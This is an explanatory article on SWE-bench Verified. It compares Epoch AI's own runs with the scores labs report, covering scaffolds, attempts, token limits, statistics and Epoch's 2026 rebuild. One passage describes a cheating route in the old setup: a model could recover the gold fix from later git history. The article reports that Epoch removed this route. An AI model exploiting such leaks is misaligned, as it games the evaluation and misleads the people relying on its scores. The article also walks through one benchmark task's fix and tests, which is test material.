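# Epoch AI's own SWE-bench Verified runs compared with the scores AI labs report

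## What SWE-bench Verified tests and who runs it

SWE-bench Verified tests whether an AI model can fix real software faults. Each of its 500 tasks is a problem that someone reported in an open-source Python project and that the project's developers later fixed. A model's score, called its resolve rate, is the share of tasks it solves. AI companies routinely report the score in their release announcements, but the same model can have more than one score because the research institute Epoch AI also runs the test itself. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports 80.0% for the company's new model, while Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, the institute's page on the model, gives 74%.

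OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best published score rose six percentage points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. A reader who compares a company's score for one model with an outside evaluator's score for another can therefore mistake a difference in test conditions for six months of progress. Whether GPT-5.2 reached 80% also depends on which score is used.

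The test has since become too easy for the newest models. Vals AI, another independent evaluator, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97% on its *SWE-bench Verified* results page on 1 September 2026, and it no longer runs the test on new releases. The older scores still matter as a record of how quickly AI coding improved.

### One task, step by step

One of the shorter tasks, labelled django__django-11099, comes from Django, a framework for building websites. It began with Grosse's bug report, *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, which explained that Django checks each new username against a pattern meant to allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. The pattern ends in a dollar sign, which in Python matches the end of the text but also matches just before a final line break, so Django would accept a username with an invisible line break at its end.

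A model taking the test gets Django's code from before the fix and the text of this bug report. It must find the right file and change it. The human-written fix that the project accepted, called the gold patch, replaced the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only at the end of the text. It changed two lines, one for each of Django's two username validators. The model isn't given the gold patch or the tests used to grade its work.

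Those tests come from the project itself, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two groups of them. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and must pass after the change. In the username task, for example, both validators must reject the name "trailingnewline" followed by a line break, as shown in Debian's *test_validators.py*, a copy of Django's test file from a later release. Tests in the second group pass on the old code and must still pass after the change, which helps catch fixes that break something else. The same Django file also tests password rules, such as that a seven-character password counts as too short, and a fix to usernames should not affect these. A model solves the task only if every test in both groups passes.

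The model's code need not match the gold patch. Grosse had also suggested changing the start of the pattern from `^` to `\A`, but Django's developers left it as it was because the two behave identically there. A model that followed the suggestion would write different code and should still pass. However, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) notes that grading uses only the test files that the original developers touched. A change can therefore pass and still break something in another part of the project.

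### Where the 500 tasks come from

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, draws its tasks from code changes that 12 Python projects had accepted. Each change fixed a reported issue and also altered the project's tests. Many of the tasks were unfair. In one, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the test required a warning with an exact wording that the issue text never mentioned. OpenAI used the benchmark in its Preparedness Framework, its system for tracking dangerous capabilities, and impossible tasks made models look less capable than they were.

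OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators had 93 software developers experienced in Python screen 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the original set. Three developers separately reviewed each task, rating from 0 to 3 how unclear the issue text was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. A rating of 2 or more from any reviewer, or any other major flaw, disqualified the task. This removed 68.3% of the tasks and left roughly 540. From these, OpenAI kept as many as it could of the tasks that would take an engineer more than an hour, chose the rest at random, and released the final set of 500 on 13 August 2024.

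The screening was deliberately strict. It kept issues that were clearly written and had a definite answer, so the test measures how well models solve problems of that kind. Brand and Denain observe that most engineers' work does not come in that form. They also estimate that 5 to 10% of the tasks in the set are flawed despite the screening.

Nearly half of the tasks come from Django, so a model's total score depends heavily on how well it handles that project. Django and four other projects (sympy, sphinx, matplotlib and scikit-learn) supply over 80% of the tasks. The reviewers judged that an experienced engineer would need less than an hour for about 90% of the set. By Vals AI's count, they put 194 tasks at less than 15 minutes, 261 at between 15 minutes and an hour, 42 at between one and four hours, and three at more than four hours. The gold patches change an average of five lines of code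 in the tasks under 15 minutes and 50 lines in those that take one to four hours.

These times are estimates and are probably too low. When the evaluation group METR had engineers attempt four of the tasks rated under 15 minutes, the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the whole scale. Brand and Denain, who report these results, add that nobody recorded how well the engineers knew the code.

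### Why a model needs a scaffold

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file, search a project or save a change by itself. Django is also too large to fit comfortably in a prompt, with about 335,000 lines of Python in a later release by Debian's count. The model therefore works on the code through other software called a scaffold, which some sources call a harness or an agent. The scaffold gives the model a prompt, a set of tools and usage limits, and runs it in a loop.

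For the username task, the scaffold might start by sending the model the issue text and a list of tools, and the model might reply with a command that searches the code for "UsernameValidator". The scaffold runs each command the model sends and returns the output, until the model submits its change or hits a limit.

A SWE-bench Verified score depends on the scaffold as well as the model. SWE-agent, an early scaffold, has a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time and an editing tool that checks the code for errors, while the related mini-SWE-agent offers only a command line. The choice can make a large difference for weaker models. When OpenAI released the Verified set, it noted that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and easier subset of the original tasks, ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold that looked up relevant text for the model to 28.3% with a more elaborate one called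 CodeR. Later models are less sensitive to the scaffold. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified makes a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model.

Scaffolds also differ in how many tries they allow. Some give the model a single attempt, or pass@1, in which it works through the task once and submits one solution. Others have the model produce several solutions and then select one to submit. If a model has a chance q of solving a task on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries is correct is 1 − (1 − q)^k. For a task that the model solves half the time, three tries raise this from 50% to 87.5%. The 87.5% is an upper limit, because the scaffold has to choose without seeing the hidden tests and will sometimes choose wrongly. Three tries also cost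 about three times as much to run. Brand and Denain recommend watching the single-attempt score, since it is closer to what a person using a coding tool experiences.

The benchmark's own leaderboard mixes these approaches, from simple loops to systems that generate several solutions and review them. SWE-bench also has a separate set of results for comparing models, in which every model uses mini-SWE-agent. Vals AI uses the same scaffold.

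### Epoch AI and its Benchmarking Hub

Epoch AI publishes its results on its Benchmarking Hub, a website that combines scores from outside sources with scores from tests it runs in-house, including SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI says it created the hub because results on AI models are scattered and hard to compare. It has limited insight into how outside evaluators produced their scores, but when it runs a test itself, it can keep the settings consistent across models and document them.

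Epoch also publishes logs for most of its in-house tests, including this one. Anyone can open a run and read each exchange with the model, the answer's score and the number of tokens (the chunks of text that models process) used. A CAPTCHA blocks bots to keep the logs out of future models' training data. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR took code changes from Epoch's runs and had four maintainers of projects in the benchmark review them.

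Epoch AI pays for most of its benchmarking with philanthropic grants and donations, along with dedicated grants and commissioned work for particular projects. It can only run models it has access to, so it can't score a model that a company keeps to itself.

AI labs have no common settings for the benchmark, so each chooses the scaffold, the number of attempts and how long the model may reason. OpenAI, for example, ran GPT-5.2 in a research environment at the maximum reasoning effort available to outside developers. A lab may also leave out tasks that fail to run on its machines. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records that OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 tasks and Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, while Epoch uses 484.

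A fixed scaffold makes for a fairer comparison between models, while a scaffold built around one model comes closer to showing the most that model can do. Epoch AI warns that tailoring the setup to each model risks tuning the setup to the test. But developers train their models with some tools more than others, so a model that has had little training with the tools in Epoch's fixed scaffold starts at a disadvantage.

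Epoch AI says its scores sometimes differ from those others report. It gives an example from a different benchmark, GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch's 16 runs averaged 55%. Epoch attributes the gap to differences in settings, but says the exact cause is hard to find because evaluators often do not publish their prompts.

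Such gaps are not typical on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI later compared reported scores with its own for one leading model from each of eight developers, and none differed by more than one standard error. Those errors were 2 to 3 points, so Epoch AI could have missed a small exaggeration, but the result is evidence against the idea that labs generally inflate their scores. GPQA Diamond needs no scaffold, so the scaffold is an obvious possible cause when scores on SWE-bench Verified differ.

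### How much of a gap could be chance

Even with identical setups, a score based on a few hundred tasks is partly luck, since another 484 issues of the same kind would give a slightly different result. If p is the share of tasks solved and n the number of tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 75% on Epoch's 484 tasks:

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 484) ≈ 0.020

For a score of 75%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 71% to 79%. The bars on Epoch's charts show one standard error, so they are about half as wide as that interval.

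Small differences in total scores are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* lists that model at 79% and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, at 77%. If the two scores came from separate samples of 484 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.7 points, which is larger than the gap.

Two runs on the same tasks can be compared more precisely, because the tasks on which they agree cancel out. If two models score about the same overall but get different results on 60 of the 484 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about √60/484, or 1.6 percentage points. This calculation requires task-by-task results, which Epoch's logs include but an announcement that gives only a percentage does not.

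So only the cruder method can be used for the two GPT-5.2 scores. The 6-point gap is a little more than twice its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The formula also leaves out any effect of the setup, such as a different scaffold or more time to reason, and running more tasks would not remove that effect. Vals AI ran GPT-5.2 on all 500 tasks with mini-SWE-agent and got 75.8%. That is 4.2 points below OpenAI's score, and chance could easily explain how far it is from Epoch's.

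## How Epoch runs the test, and what its 2026 rebuild changed

On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI updated its SWE-bench Verified setup from v1 to v2.0.0, replacing most of it, and reran its key models. Epoch reports that their performance improved "significantly". Because the models had not changed, the rebuild is close to an experiment on how much the setup matters, and it suggests that Epoch's earlier scores understated what the models could do.

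### The old setup

The code for v1 is public on GitHub in tadamcz's *Epoch AI implementation of SWE-Bench*. The latest files date from May 2025, so Epoch may have changed some details between then and the rebuild. The code runs on Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, and takes its file tools from the SWE-agent scaffold.

Under v1, a model could open a file, jump to a line, scroll, and search for file names or text. It saw 100 lines at a time. It edited code by supplying the text to find and its replacement. It also had a command line, where each command could run for up to five minutes, and a tool for submitting its work. It had no network access, so it couldn't look up the real fix online. Epoch ran each task once and gave the model no feedback on its submission.

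A model has to call these tools correctly to make even a fix as small as the one in the Django username task. Brand and Denain found that some models often could not call v1's tools and failed the task as a result. A model could therefore fail a task even if it knew how to fix the fault.

Brand and Denain don't say which models had this trouble or how many tasks they failed because of it. One possible cause is that SWE-agent's editor works on whichever file is open, so a model trained with an editor that takes a file name with every edit might send the wrong instructions. SWE-agent also included an editing tool designed for Anthropic's Claude models, but v1 followed SWE-agent's default settings and left it out. A model that had trouble with the editor could still have changed files from the command line, though its failed attempts would have used up part of its token allowance.

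Failed tool calls may have lowered some models' scores considerably. DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 33% with v1's tools, while its developer reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. They may explain only part of that gap, since the two scaffolds differ in other ways.

### The new setup

Under v2, a model has a command line, a text editor modelled on Anthropic's and a patch tool modelled on OpenAI's. Epoch AI chose this editor and patch tool because they are associated with the two leading providers of coding models and other developers often adopt them. Both tools have also changed little over several generations of models, so most models should have had practice with at least one of them.

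Epoch also rewrote the prompt. The new version is close to the one SWE-bench's developers use when they give models only a command line. It describes the issue, the project, the tools and the token allowance, and it tells the model not to change the project's tests. The v1 prompt did not mention the tests.

That instruction matters because grading discards the model's edits to certain test files. In the v1 code that tadamcz published, the grader restores the test files that the original developers had changed, then adds the developers' new tests. Suppose a model renamed one of Django's username validators and updated the tests to match. Its code might work, but the project's own tests would fail because they use the old name. Telling the model to leave the tests alone gives it a reason to keep existing names and return values.

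The rebuild also removed a way to cheat. Each task comes with a copy of the project in git, which records every change to the code. In v1, that record included changes made after the issue, potentially including the fix itself. A model could find them by switching to a later release of the project or by recovering leftover changes that no longer belonged to any release. In a post about running the benchmark faster, Epoch AI described the problem and judged that models of the time were unlikely to exploit it but future ones might. In v2, Epoch deletes all history after the issue and keeps the earlier history.

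| | v1 | v2 |
|---|---|---|
| File tools | SWE-agent's 100-line viewer and search-and-replace editor | Anthropic-style text editor and OpenAI-style patch tool |
| Command line | Yes | Yes |
| Network access | No | No |
| Prompt forbids changing tests | No | Yes |
| Token limit per task | 1 million in total | 2 million uncached and 20 million cached |
| Updates on token use | Only if the model stopped using tools without submitting | After every turn |
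| Project history after the issue | Available | Removed |

### How far the token limits go

The v2 limits are more generous than they look because of how tokens add up. A language model has no memory between turns, so the scaffold resends the whole conversation each time. AI companies store, or cache, the text the model has already processed, which makes it cheaper to read again. In a sample price list in UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, part of the Inspect documentation, cached text costs a tenth as much as new input for one model and a twentieth for another.

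In v1, Epoch AI counted cached tokens in full. It says that it added up the input and output tokens of every request, and that most of the tokens in its runs were cached. Inspect also counts all tokens by default.

As an illustration, suppose that a conversation grows by 5,000 tokens a turn, including the model's own output. The first turn uses 5,000 tokens, the second uses 10,000, and so on. After n turns, the v1 total is:

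5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 2,500 × n × (n + 1)

That comes to 950,000 tokens after turn 19 and 1,050,000 after turn 20, so the model passes v1's limit on turn 20, though the conversation itself is only 100,000 tokens long.

Under v2, if caching works perfectly, only the 5,000 new tokens in each turn count towards the uncached limit. The older text counts towards the cached limit, and its total after n turns is:

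5,000 × (0 + 1 + … + (n − 1)) = 2,500 × n × (n − 1)

This total passes 20 million tokens on turn 90, when the model has used only 450,000 of its 2 million uncached tokens. The model gets four and a half times as many turns as under v1. If caching failed completely, every token would count as uncached, and the model would pass the 2 million limit on turn 28.

In both versions, when a model runs out of tokens, Epoch grades the code as it stands, so the model can still pass if it has already made the right change.

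It is unclear how often v1's token limit affected the results. When Epoch AI tested three models from 2024 and early 2025 with a lower limit of 300,000 tokens per task, each run used 100 to 150 million tokens over 500 tasks. That is an average of 200,000 to 300,000 per task, most of the limit. The usual v1 limit was more than three times as high and would have stopped fewer attempts. Under v2, Epoch AI has seen models reach the limits only in unusual cases, such as getting stuck in a loop.

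### How much the scores rose, and why

Epoch AI's methodology page does not give the size of the improvement, and its default chart shows only results from v2 onwards. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified*, an unsigned blog post about the update, reports that many scores jumped, but it gives only one Epoch score for each model it mentions, 68% for GPT-5.1 and 74% for GPT-5.2. Neither source gives v1 and v2 scores for the same model, so they cannot show how many points the rebuild added.

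Both runs in such a pair use almost the same tasks, so a real rise in score would be easier to tell from chance. Pairs for several models would also show whether the rebuild raised some models' scores more than others'.

METR, which used Epoch's v1 runs in its study of code reviews, noticed that these scores tended to be lower than the labs' and suggested that Epoch's setup was less optimised for high scores. The rebuild supports that explanation, since the same models scored higher after Epoch changed the setup.

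Epoch changed the tools, the prompt, the token limits and the environment together, so we can't tell which change was responsible for a difference in scores. Familiar tools and a larger token allowance should raise scores, while removing the later project history can only lower the score of a model that had been using it to find answers. If that removal lowered a model's score by two points and the other changes raised it by eight, the score would rise by six.

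The changes could also affect one another. A larger token allowance does little for a model that cannot use the editor, and a model that makes fewer failed calls needs fewer tokens. To separate the effects fully, Epoch would have to run each model 16 times, once for every combination of the four changes.

The tools are probably the main cause. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI ranks the scaffold as the biggest influence on scores in tests like this one. The environment usually matters little unless it is broken or lets models cheat on many tasks. But Epoch counts the prompt as part of the scaffold, so its ranking doesn't show whether the new tools mattered more than the instruction about tests.

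If the tools were the main cause, the rebuild should have brought much larger gains to models that often failed to call SWE-agent's tools than to models that already handled them well.

### Changes since the rebuild

Epoch made three smaller updates in the following weeks and expected none to affect existing scores. On 13 February it moved to a newer version of Inspect (v2.0.1). The same day it fixed an error in how it counted reasoning tokens for Google's models and added two more scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex (v2.0.2). On 6 March it cleaned up how it supplies tools to newer OpenAI models (v2.0.3).

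Claude Code and Codex are Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding products, so they are closer to how customers use the models than Epoch's own simple loop is. They also allow a cleaner test of the scaffold's effect than the rebuild did, because Epoch can run the same model in its own loop and in Claude Code, with the same tasks and grading. A difference between the two scores, beyond what chance would produce, would then come from the scaffold. But Epoch's results no longer all come from one scaffold, so a reader comparing two models has to check which scaffold each score used.

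Epoch's scaffold is no longer identical for every model. Since v2.0.2, OpenAI models released after GPT-5.1 have used OpenAI's own versions of the patch tool and the command line, while other models use the general ones. This makes unfamiliar tools less likely to hold back newer OpenAI models, but it also makes the comparison with other companies' models slightly less uniform.

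## How the labs get their figures, and what explains the gaps

Even after the rebuild, the labs' scores are higher than Epoch's for most models. The table below compares them for ten models. The Epoch scores, except DeepSeek's, come from Epoch AI's model pages *GPT-5*, *GPT-5.1*, *GPT-5.2* and *Claude Opus 4.7*, which also list rival models. Some of the labs' figures come from two directories of published scores. Wizwand's *Agentic Coding on SWE-Bench Verified (Pass@1)* supplies the figure for Gemini 3 Pro, and There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* supplies those for Gemini 3.1 Pro and the three Claude Opus models.

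| Model | Epoch score | Epoch version | Lab score | Lab's setup | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 33% | v1 | 57.6% | Agentless scaffold | 24.6 |
| GPT-5 | 74% | Probably v2 | 74.9% | 477 tasks, prompt stressing verification | 0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | Probably v2 | 77.2% | Two tools, extra prompt text, average of 10 runs | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 68% | v2 | 76.3% | All 500 tasks, high reasoning effort | 8.3 |
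| Gemini 3 Pro | 73% | Probably v2 | 76.2% | Single attempt | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77% | Probably v2 | 80.9% | No parallel attempts | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74% | v2 | 80.0% | Maximum reasoning effort | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | Probably v2 | 80.8% | Average of 25 runs | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | v2 | 80.6% | Reasoning on | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83% | v2 | 87.6% | Reasoning on | 4.6 |

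Epoch's model pages don't list the version used for each score. gu-log links the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scores to the v2 rebuild, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 came out after it. The other scores from those pages are probably v2 as well, since Epoch reran its key models.

METR's code-review study gives a rough idea of the older gaps. It covered v1 runs on 95 tasks from three projects, of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 63 (66%), GPT-5 passed 61 (64%) and Claude Opus 4 passed 60 (63%). These counts may be slightly low because METR excluded about 2% of the code changes, which were corrupted. The standard error is about 5 points because there are so few tasks, but METR found that pass rates on this subset were close to those on the full set.

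On these figures, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each scored about 11 points lower under v1 than their developers reported. The rebuild seems to have closed nearly all of that gap for GPT-5 and a little under half of it for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### The scaffold

DeepSeek used Agentless, a scaffold that takes the model through a fixed sequence of steps. The model finds the code that probably needs changing and writes several possible fixes, then the scaffold tests them and picks one. Because the model never chooses a tool, it can't fail by calling one incorrectly, as some models did under v1.

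Brand and Denain report that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 23% with SWE-agent and 33.2% with Agentless. The gap between DeepSeek's reported score and Epoch's is more than twice as large as that difference. Part of the gap may arise because Agentless writes several fixes for each task, while Epoch allowed only one.

Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold shifts scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. These differences are large enough to account for the v1 gaps in METR's subset. They are less useful for explaining the gaps that remain under v2, because Epoch's tools are now much closer to the labs'.

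Anthropic described the scaffold it used to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model gets a prompt, a command line and an editing tool, and chooses each step itself. In one example, it wrote a script that reproduced the fault, changed the code, and ran the script again to check the fix, in 12 steps. Other tasks took more than 100 turns. Anthropic used the same two kinds of tool for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Epoch's v2 has both.

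OpenAI's setup for GPT-5.1 had a patch tool, as v2 does. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025) says the model had to write its patches in JSON, a strict data format in which a misplaced quotation mark can invalidate the whole call. The format probably matters little, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored about the same when it could write its tool calls as plain text.

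Some models are also more sensitive to the scaffold than others. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* lists results for the same models in three public scaffolds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 76% in SWE-agent, 74.6% in OpenHands and 68.4% in mini-SWE-agent, a spread of almost 8 points. Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 77.8% and 79% in all three.

### Several attempts at each task

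Anthropic published two scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The lower one, 62.3%, came from a single attempt at each task. Eleven of the 500 tasks did not work on Anthropic's machines, and the company counted them as failures. In the appendix to its announcement, Anthropic explains how it got the higher score:

1. It dropped the 11 broken tasks, leaving 489.
2. It ran the model several times in parallel on each task.
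3. It discarded any change that broke the project's existing tests, which the model could see. It did not use the hidden tests.
4. It had a scoring model rank the remaining changes, and submitted the best one.

The result was 70.3%. Dropping the broken tasks accounts for some of the rise, since the same number of solved tasks is a larger share of 489:

62.3% × 500 / 489 ≈ 63.7%

About 1.4 of the 8 points came from leaving out tasks, and the other 6.6 came from making several attempts and choosing among them.

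Anthropic's later headline scores do not use this method. Anthropic says its 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the average of 10 runs, each with one attempt at all 500 tasks. Averaging makes a score steadier but doesn't raise it, because a task the model solves in half of its runs counts as half a task. With parallel attempts the same model reached 82.0%, according to R&D World. That figure is 11 points above Epoch's 71%, compared with 6 points for the averaged score.

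The scores for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 also exclude parallel attempts. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, which tracks Anthropic's results, leaves out the high-compute scores so that the rest are comparable. Parallel attempts therefore can't explain the gaps for these three Claude models.

### The connection to the model

Outside evaluators reach a model through an API, the interface that lets their software send it requests. OpenAI has two main ones, the older Chat Completions API and the newer Responses API. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reported gains of up to 3 points on SWE-bench Verified from the Responses API. One likely reason is that this API can carry the model's reasoning from one turn to the next. With Chat Completions, the model loses that reasoning and may have to redo it.

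This should matter less for newer OpenAI models, which Epoch now runs with OpenAI's own patch tool and command line through the Responses API. But Epoch may have run GPT-5.2 before making that change, so up to 3 points of that model's 6-point gap could still come from the API connection.

Open-weight models such as DeepSeek's pose another problem because many companies host them, some badly. When Epoch AI tried several hosts on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, some returned empty or cut-off answers and others had lower length limits than they advertised. Epoch says it normally resolves such errors before publishing a score, but an undisclosed limit that shortens a model's answers could be harder to spot.

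### Tasks left out

OpenAI's 74.9% for GPT-5 covers 477 of the 500 tasks, because the other 23 did not run reliably on its machines. GPT-5 solved about 357 of the 477, so its score on the full set would have been between 71.4% (357/500), if it had failed the other 23, and 76.0% (380/500), if it had solved them all.

Three months later OpenAI gave GPT-5's score on all 500 tasks as 72.8%, or 364 solved. If nothing else had changed, GPT-5 would have solved only about 7 of the 23 missing tasks, far below its usual rate. But OpenAI may have changed its scaffold in the meantime, so the 2.1-point drop doesn't reliably show how much leaving out those tasks had raised the score. The new score is slightly below Epoch's 74%, which reverses the small gap in the table.

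The 23 missing tasks were unrepresentative of the full set. Seven come from matplotlib, a charting library, and only two come from Django, which supplies nearly half of the full set. Old tasks often fail for reasons unrelated to the model. For example, a test may need internet access, or a project may no longer work with the software it depends on.

Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks and expects the effect on scores to be negligible. It checked this against results from SWE-bench's own developers, in which GPT-5 mini scored 59.9% on all 500 tasks and would have scored 59.8% without the 16. Leaving them out could change a score by at most 3.2 points, if a model solved every other task and none of these. That is unlikely, since at least one model has solved 11 of the 16.

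Epoch's 74% score for GPT-5.2 means the model solved about 358 of 484 tasks. On all 500 tasks, it would score between 71.6% and 74.8%, depending on how many of the other 16 it solved. That is still well below the 80.0% OpenAI reports. OpenAI and Anthropic have also moved to the full 500 tasks, so leaving out tasks explains little of the gap for recent models.

### Reasoning effort and prompt wording

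Many models have an adjustable setting for how long they reason before they act. OpenAI used the top setting for both GPT-5.2 ("xhigh") and GPT-5.1 ("high"). But GPT-5.1 does no extra reasoning by default, so an evaluator who didn't change the setting would be testing a weaker version of the model.

Epoch's 68% score for GPT-5.1 looks low. Epoch scores the model 6 points below GPT-5, while OpenAI scores it 3.5 points above. Vals AI scores the two models almost equally, at 69.8% and 69.0%. A lower effort setting at Epoch would explain this, but Epoch's page for GPT-5.1 does not state the setting, and some of the difference could be chance.

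Higher reasoning effort seems to raise scores by a few points. Tabbit, which copied rows from SWE-bench's leaderboard, lists GPT-5.2 at 71.8% with high effort and 69.0% with no effort level given, both in the same version of mini-SWE-agent. The high-effort run cost 52 cents a task and the other cost 27 cents. Vals AI spent $1.45 a task on the same model in mini-SWE-agent and got 75.8%. It may have let the model reason for longer.

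In Anthropic's figures, Claude Opus 4.5's score also varied with the effort setting. The model matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 at medium effort and beat it by 4.3 points at high effort, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

The labs also adjust their prompts. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt that stressed checking solutions thoroughly, and said the same prompt did not help its earlier model o3. Anthropic told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write its own tests before starting on the problem and to use its tools as much as possible, "ideally more than 100 times", a target that Epoch's prompt does not include.

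Anthropic calls its addition minor but doesn't give a score without it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%, and 81.42% with a modified prompt, which puts the effect at about 0.6 points for a strong model. It could be larger for a model that tends to stop too early.

### Do the labs' own tools score higher?

Vals AI ran two models in both the minimal mini-SWE-agent and their developers' own coding products, and found that a model does not always do best in its developer's product.

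| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Developer's product | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 85.8% in Claude Code | $1.92 against $0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 76.4% in Codex | $1.36 against $0.65 |

The 2.8-point difference for Claude Opus 4.8 could be chance. The 6.2-point difference for GPT-5.5 is less likely to be, since it is about two and a half times the standard error for separate samples. GPT-5.5 also scored 76.2% in Factory, a third company's product.

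GPT-5.5 took about seven minutes per task in mini-SWE-agent and under two minutes in Codex. A company that sells a coding tool has to care about speed and cost, so its default settings may stop the model sooner than a benchmark run would. That can't fully explain the products' lower scores, because Factory took almost as long as mini-SWE-agent and scored no better than Codex.

GPT-5.5's lower scores in the two products came mostly from the easier tasks. It solved 92% of the tasks rated under 15 minutes in mini-SWE-agent, but 86% or 87% in the products. It solved about half of the tasks rated at one to four hours in all three. This suggests the products weren't simply cutting the model off too early, which should have hurt the longer tasks most, although there are only 42 of those.

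A model trained for a product doesn't always score higher than the general model. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) gives 73.7% for GPT-5.1-Codex, a version made for Codex, at high effort. The general GPT-5.1 scored 76.3% at the same setting.

The setups behind the labs' headline scores can be quite simple, as Anthropic's is, and they differ from Epoch's mainly in effort settings and prompts. A gap between Epoch's score and a lab's therefore doesn't show that Epoch should have used the lab's product.

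### Weak setups or tuned ones?

The remaining gap may exist because Epoch's general setup still doesn't bring out everything the models can do, which evaluators call under-elicitation. Alternatively, the labs may have tuned their setups to this test, so their scores overstate how well the models would do on other code.

The rebuild showed that under-elicitation caused part of the gap under v1. The evidence for v2 is less direct. Vals AI built its setup separately, and its scores differ from Epoch's by an average of 0.2 points for the nine non-DeepSeek models in the first table. The labs' scores average about 4 points higher than both, so a fault specific to Epoch is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap.

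That agreement doesn't show which reading is right, since two general-purpose setups could fall short in the same way. Willison (2026) sees the same limit in SWE-bench's own runs, which give every model the same prompt (*SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*).

There is some evidence of tuning. OpenAI's remark about o3 shows that the company tried a prompt on two models and kept it for the one that improved. Reporting the best of several setups tried on the same 500 tasks also raises a score through luck. If luck moves each run by about 1 point, the best of five equally good setups will score about 1.2 points above their average. Averaging 10 runs for each setup, as Anthropic did for its reported Claude Sonnet 4.5 score, would cut that to about 0.4 points.

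OpenAI argued in February 2026 that models were increasingly being trained on the test's problems. A model that has memorized a fix can reproduce it in Epoch's runs as well as the lab's, so this contamination can raise both scores without creating a gap between them.

Results from public scaffolds favour the explanation that Epoch's setup under-elicits the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 76% in SWE-agent is close to Anthropic's 77.2%, and Claude Opus 4.5's 79% in OpenHands is within 2 points of Anthropic's 80.9%. Anthropic built neither scaffold, so its scores don't seem to depend on a private technique. However, SWE-agent comes from the same research group as SWE-bench and may suit this test better than it suits other work.

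A better check would be to run a lab's exact setup and Epoch's on new issues the models had not seen. If the lab's setup still scored higher, Epoch's had been understating what the models can do. If it no longer did, the lab had tuned its setup to the test.

Under-elicitation seems to explain the larger part of the remaining gap. Higher reasoning effort appears to add 3 to 4 points, about the size of the average gap, and it should help on unfamiliar code as well. This explanation holds only if Epoch ran the models at lower effort than the labs did, which could be checked in its run logs.

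## What the scores say about software-engineering milestones

### When did a model first pass 80%?

A gap of about 4 points can change the date of a milestone by months. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to score above 80% by the labs' own figures, ahead of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 77.9% and Gemini 3 Pro at 76.2%, according to Outlook Business's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Opus 4.5, to Challenge ChatGPT & Gemini*. Anthropic announced the model on 24 November 2025 with a score of 80.9%, according to Trilogy AI's *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.5*.

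Opus 4.5 was first only if each model gets a single attempt at each task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released two months earlier, reached 82.0% when Anthropic ran several attempts at each task in parallel.

On fixed scaffolds, Opus 4.5 scored only 76.4% at Vals AI and 77% at Epoch. Claude Opus 4.7 appears to be the first released model to score above 80% at both. It came out on 16 April 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026), almost five months after Opus 4.5. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher at Vals AI but, judging by CodingFleet's timeline, came out about a week later.

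By then Anthropic also had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it had not released to the public but for which it reported 93.9%. Neither Vals AI nor Epoch lists a score for it, so their results show only when a model that outsiders could test first reached the milestone.

| Model | Date | Lab score | Vals AI | Epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 80.9% | 76.4% | 77% |
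| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 80.8% | 78.2% | 79% |
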